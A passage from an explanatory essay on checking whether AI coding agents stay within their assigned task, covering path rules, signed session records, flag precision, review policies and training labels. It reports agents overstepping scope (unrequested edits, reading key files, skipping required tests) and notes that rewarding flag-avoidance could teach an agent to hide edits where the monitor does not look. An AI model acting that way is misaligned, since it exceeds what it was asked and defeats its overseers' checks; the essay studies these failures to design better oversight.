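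A check on the diff would also have missed many of the breaches, since 50.3% of those in runs that solved the task were visible only in the record of the agent's run. For example, two agents could submit identical diffs even if only one had run the tests before committing, as the project required. Dang and colleagues describe these breaches as occurring before the final commit, although the category also includes rules about disclosing how the work was done. A check on the diff can miss breaches of scope in the same way. If the refund agent had read a file of access keys while working, this would not appear in any of its five edits.

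SWE-CC excludes rules that depend on human judgment, meaning any rule whose violation can't be described without a word such as "reasonably" or "appropriate". That test would exclude "Make only the edits that the task plainly requires", so the benchmark's success with 823 other rules doesn't show that scope can be checked the same way.

### The missing task record

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) explains that a policy engine can check whether a change has a named owner or whether the agent's model is on an approved list, because both checks compare recorded fields. It can't decide in the same way whether a diff satisfies a requirement written in prose. The shop's OPA rule avoided this problem only because somebody had already translated "fix the rounding error in refunds" into a list of two paths.

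Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, propose a signed record for each commit that would identify the agent sessions behind it and could link to the task. A separate program, such as a language model, would read the session logs, assess whether the agent had kept to the task, and sign its assessment. An ordinary policy engine could then check that assessment like any other field.

This gives the engine something to compare, but it leaves the difficult judgment to the language model. A signature shows that nobody has altered the record since it was signed, not that the verdict is right. The link to the task is optional in the proposed format, and a scope check would have to require it. Kainan and Hershman don't report on the system in operation, so there are no figures for its precision or recall.

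As a simpler start, the shop could have the developer record the exact wording of the task, the files it should need, and anything off-limits before the agent begins. The record would be kept where the agent can't access it. If the fix turned out to need a helper in ledger.py, the agent would ask to add that file, and the record would show who approved it.

Giving the agent this record might also prevent some overstepping. In the paired tests by Qu and colleagues, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do. Agents did worse in SWE-CC, where they broke about a third of the applicable rules even with the full list available. But more than 20 rules applied to a typical run, and a few limits written for one task are probably easier to follow.

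### How many flags would be right?

Even a rough task record could greatly improve a path rule's precision. Take an illustrative 1,000 changes, of which 100 contain an out-of-scope edit. A path rule flags 30% of those 100 changes and 6% of the other 900:

- **Correct flags:** 100 × 30% = 30
- **False flags:** 900 × 6% = 54
- **Precision:** 30 ÷ (30 + 54) ≈ 36%

If the rule ignores any path that the task record names, and this removes 40 of the false flags, precision rises to 30 ÷ 44, or 68%. This assumes the exemption hides no real problems, which is a little optimistic because an agent can also overstep inside a file that the task names.

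As with the earlier invented check, precision falls when overstepping is rarer. If *b* is the share of changes with an out-of-scope edit, *r* is the rule's recall and *f* is the share of other changes that it wrongly flags, then:

precision = *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The table applies this formula to both versions of the rule, with *b* at 10% and at 2%:

| | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
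|---|---|---|---|
| Path rule, 10% overstep | 30 | 54 | 36% |
| With exemptions, 10% overstep | 30 | 14 | 68% |
| Path rule, 2% overstep | 6 | 59 | 9% |
| With exemptions, 2% overstep | 6 | 15 | 28% |

A team could move between these rows without changing its rule. On the benchmark by Qu and colleagues, one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one agent program and 27.7% in another. Switching to an agent that oversteps less often would be good for the codebase, but a larger share of the rule's flags would be wrong.

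None of these versions comes near Google's 10% limit on useless warnings in code review. With 30 correct flags, the rule could wrongly flag at most three of 900 in-scope changes and stay within that limit. The best row is closer to the fix rate of just over 70% for Infer at Facebook, but developers may be less patient with a warning about an unrequested tidy-up than with one about a crash.

Exemptions don't improve recall either. In every row, the rule misses 70% of the changes that overstep.

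### Refuse, ask or log

The response to a flag should depend on how often the flag is right and how much damage a missed edit could do. Blocking all 84 changes flagged by the first rule would stop 54 that had nothing wrong with them, but only logging them would let a dangerous deployment edit through.

Refusing changes makes sense for a few files that almost no agent task should touch, such as the task record and the rules that check it. As with a push rule, a reviewer couldn't approve an exception, so people would need a separate way to change these files, though they should rarely need it.

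A required review makes sense where false flags are common but a missed out-of-scope edit would do serious harm. In the earlier example, reviewing the shop's 40 workflow edits took 400 minutes a month, and two of the edits were out of scope. That is 200 minutes of review for each out-of-scope edit, even if the reviewer catches both. The reviews save time overall if a missed one would cause more than 200 minutes of extra work on average. A broken deployment could easily cause that much, but an unrequested tidy-up usually wouldn't.

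For less risky files, the shop could ask for a reason instead of a review. Everything else outside the task record would go into a log:

| Response | Where it applies | Effect on the refund change |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The task record, the scope rules and the job that runs them | None |
| Require a review | Workflow files | A platform engineer reviews deploy.yml |
| Ask for a reason | Dependency files | The agent must explain the new library or remove it |
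| Log only | Other files that the task record doesn't name | The log lists ledger.py |

The agent would probably struggle to justify the library, which the fix doesn't need. The ledger refactor would still get through unless the payments team questioned it during its normal review. That is a weakness, but the shop has no evidence yet that a warning about such files would be right often enough to be worth showing.

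The log can provide that evidence if somebody checks samples from it each month, as in a log-only trial. If most of the logged ledger edits proved out of scope, the shop could start asking for a reason there too. The override records would show whether any of the stricter rules should be relaxed.

### Where the human record may not carry over

The evidence about ignored warnings comes from people, who find it tedious to redo their work. An agent can undo an edit in minutes and doesn't tire of repeated requests. The shop could therefore send each flag to the agent first and tell it to either remove the edit or explain why the task needs it. A precision of 36% is easier to accept if developers see only the flags that remain after this step.

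However, removing edits automatically can break a good fix. Goel and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning up patches after the agent had finished. In the first, the model had to justify each block of its own diff, and the researchers dropped any block it couldn't justify. In the second, a program removed any block that the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests didn't need:

| | Model justifies its edits | Tests decide |
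|---|---|---|
| Share of removed blocks that were unneeded | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Share of unneeded blocks removed | 35.5% | 67.3% |
| Patches that still solved the task | 98.2% | 89.1% |

The tests found more of the unneeded code, but about one patch in nine stopped working. The comparison is approximate because the two methods covered different sets of patches, but it suggests that an agent should be free to answer a flag with an explanation, and that the full tests should run again whenever the agent removes code.

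Agents also produce far more changes. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. If the shop's volume grew from 1,000 changes to 5,000, the first path rule would produce 420 flags instead of 84. Easier corrections help only if the number of cases that reach a person grows more slowly than the number of changes.

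Some teams are dropping pull requests. Zed, which makes a code editor, has built Delta, a tool that lets developers review and integrate changes within their conversations with agents. Zed has turned off pull requests for Delta's own code, so a gate that runs on pull requests would never run there. But the conversation presumably includes the developer's request, which ordinary gates lack.

### Flags as training labels

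A team that trains or fine-tunes its own agent might want examples of overstepping. Goel and colleagues recommend a similar step, removing code that the tests don't need from example solutions before training a model on them. The path rule's flags would make poor labels, however. The rule's precision is 36%, so nearly two thirds of the changes labelled as overstepping would be fine, and the agent might learn to avoid workflow files even when its task is to repair one. The 916 unflagged changes would include 70 that did overstep, so a ledger refactor could become an example of good work. Rewarding the agent for avoiding flags could also teach it to put unrequested edits in files that the rule doesn't watch. It would be safer to use labels from changes that a person has compared with the task, including overrides whose reasons someone has checked. The team should keep some of those changes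 out of training to test whether the agent has learned to respect the task or only to avoid the rule.
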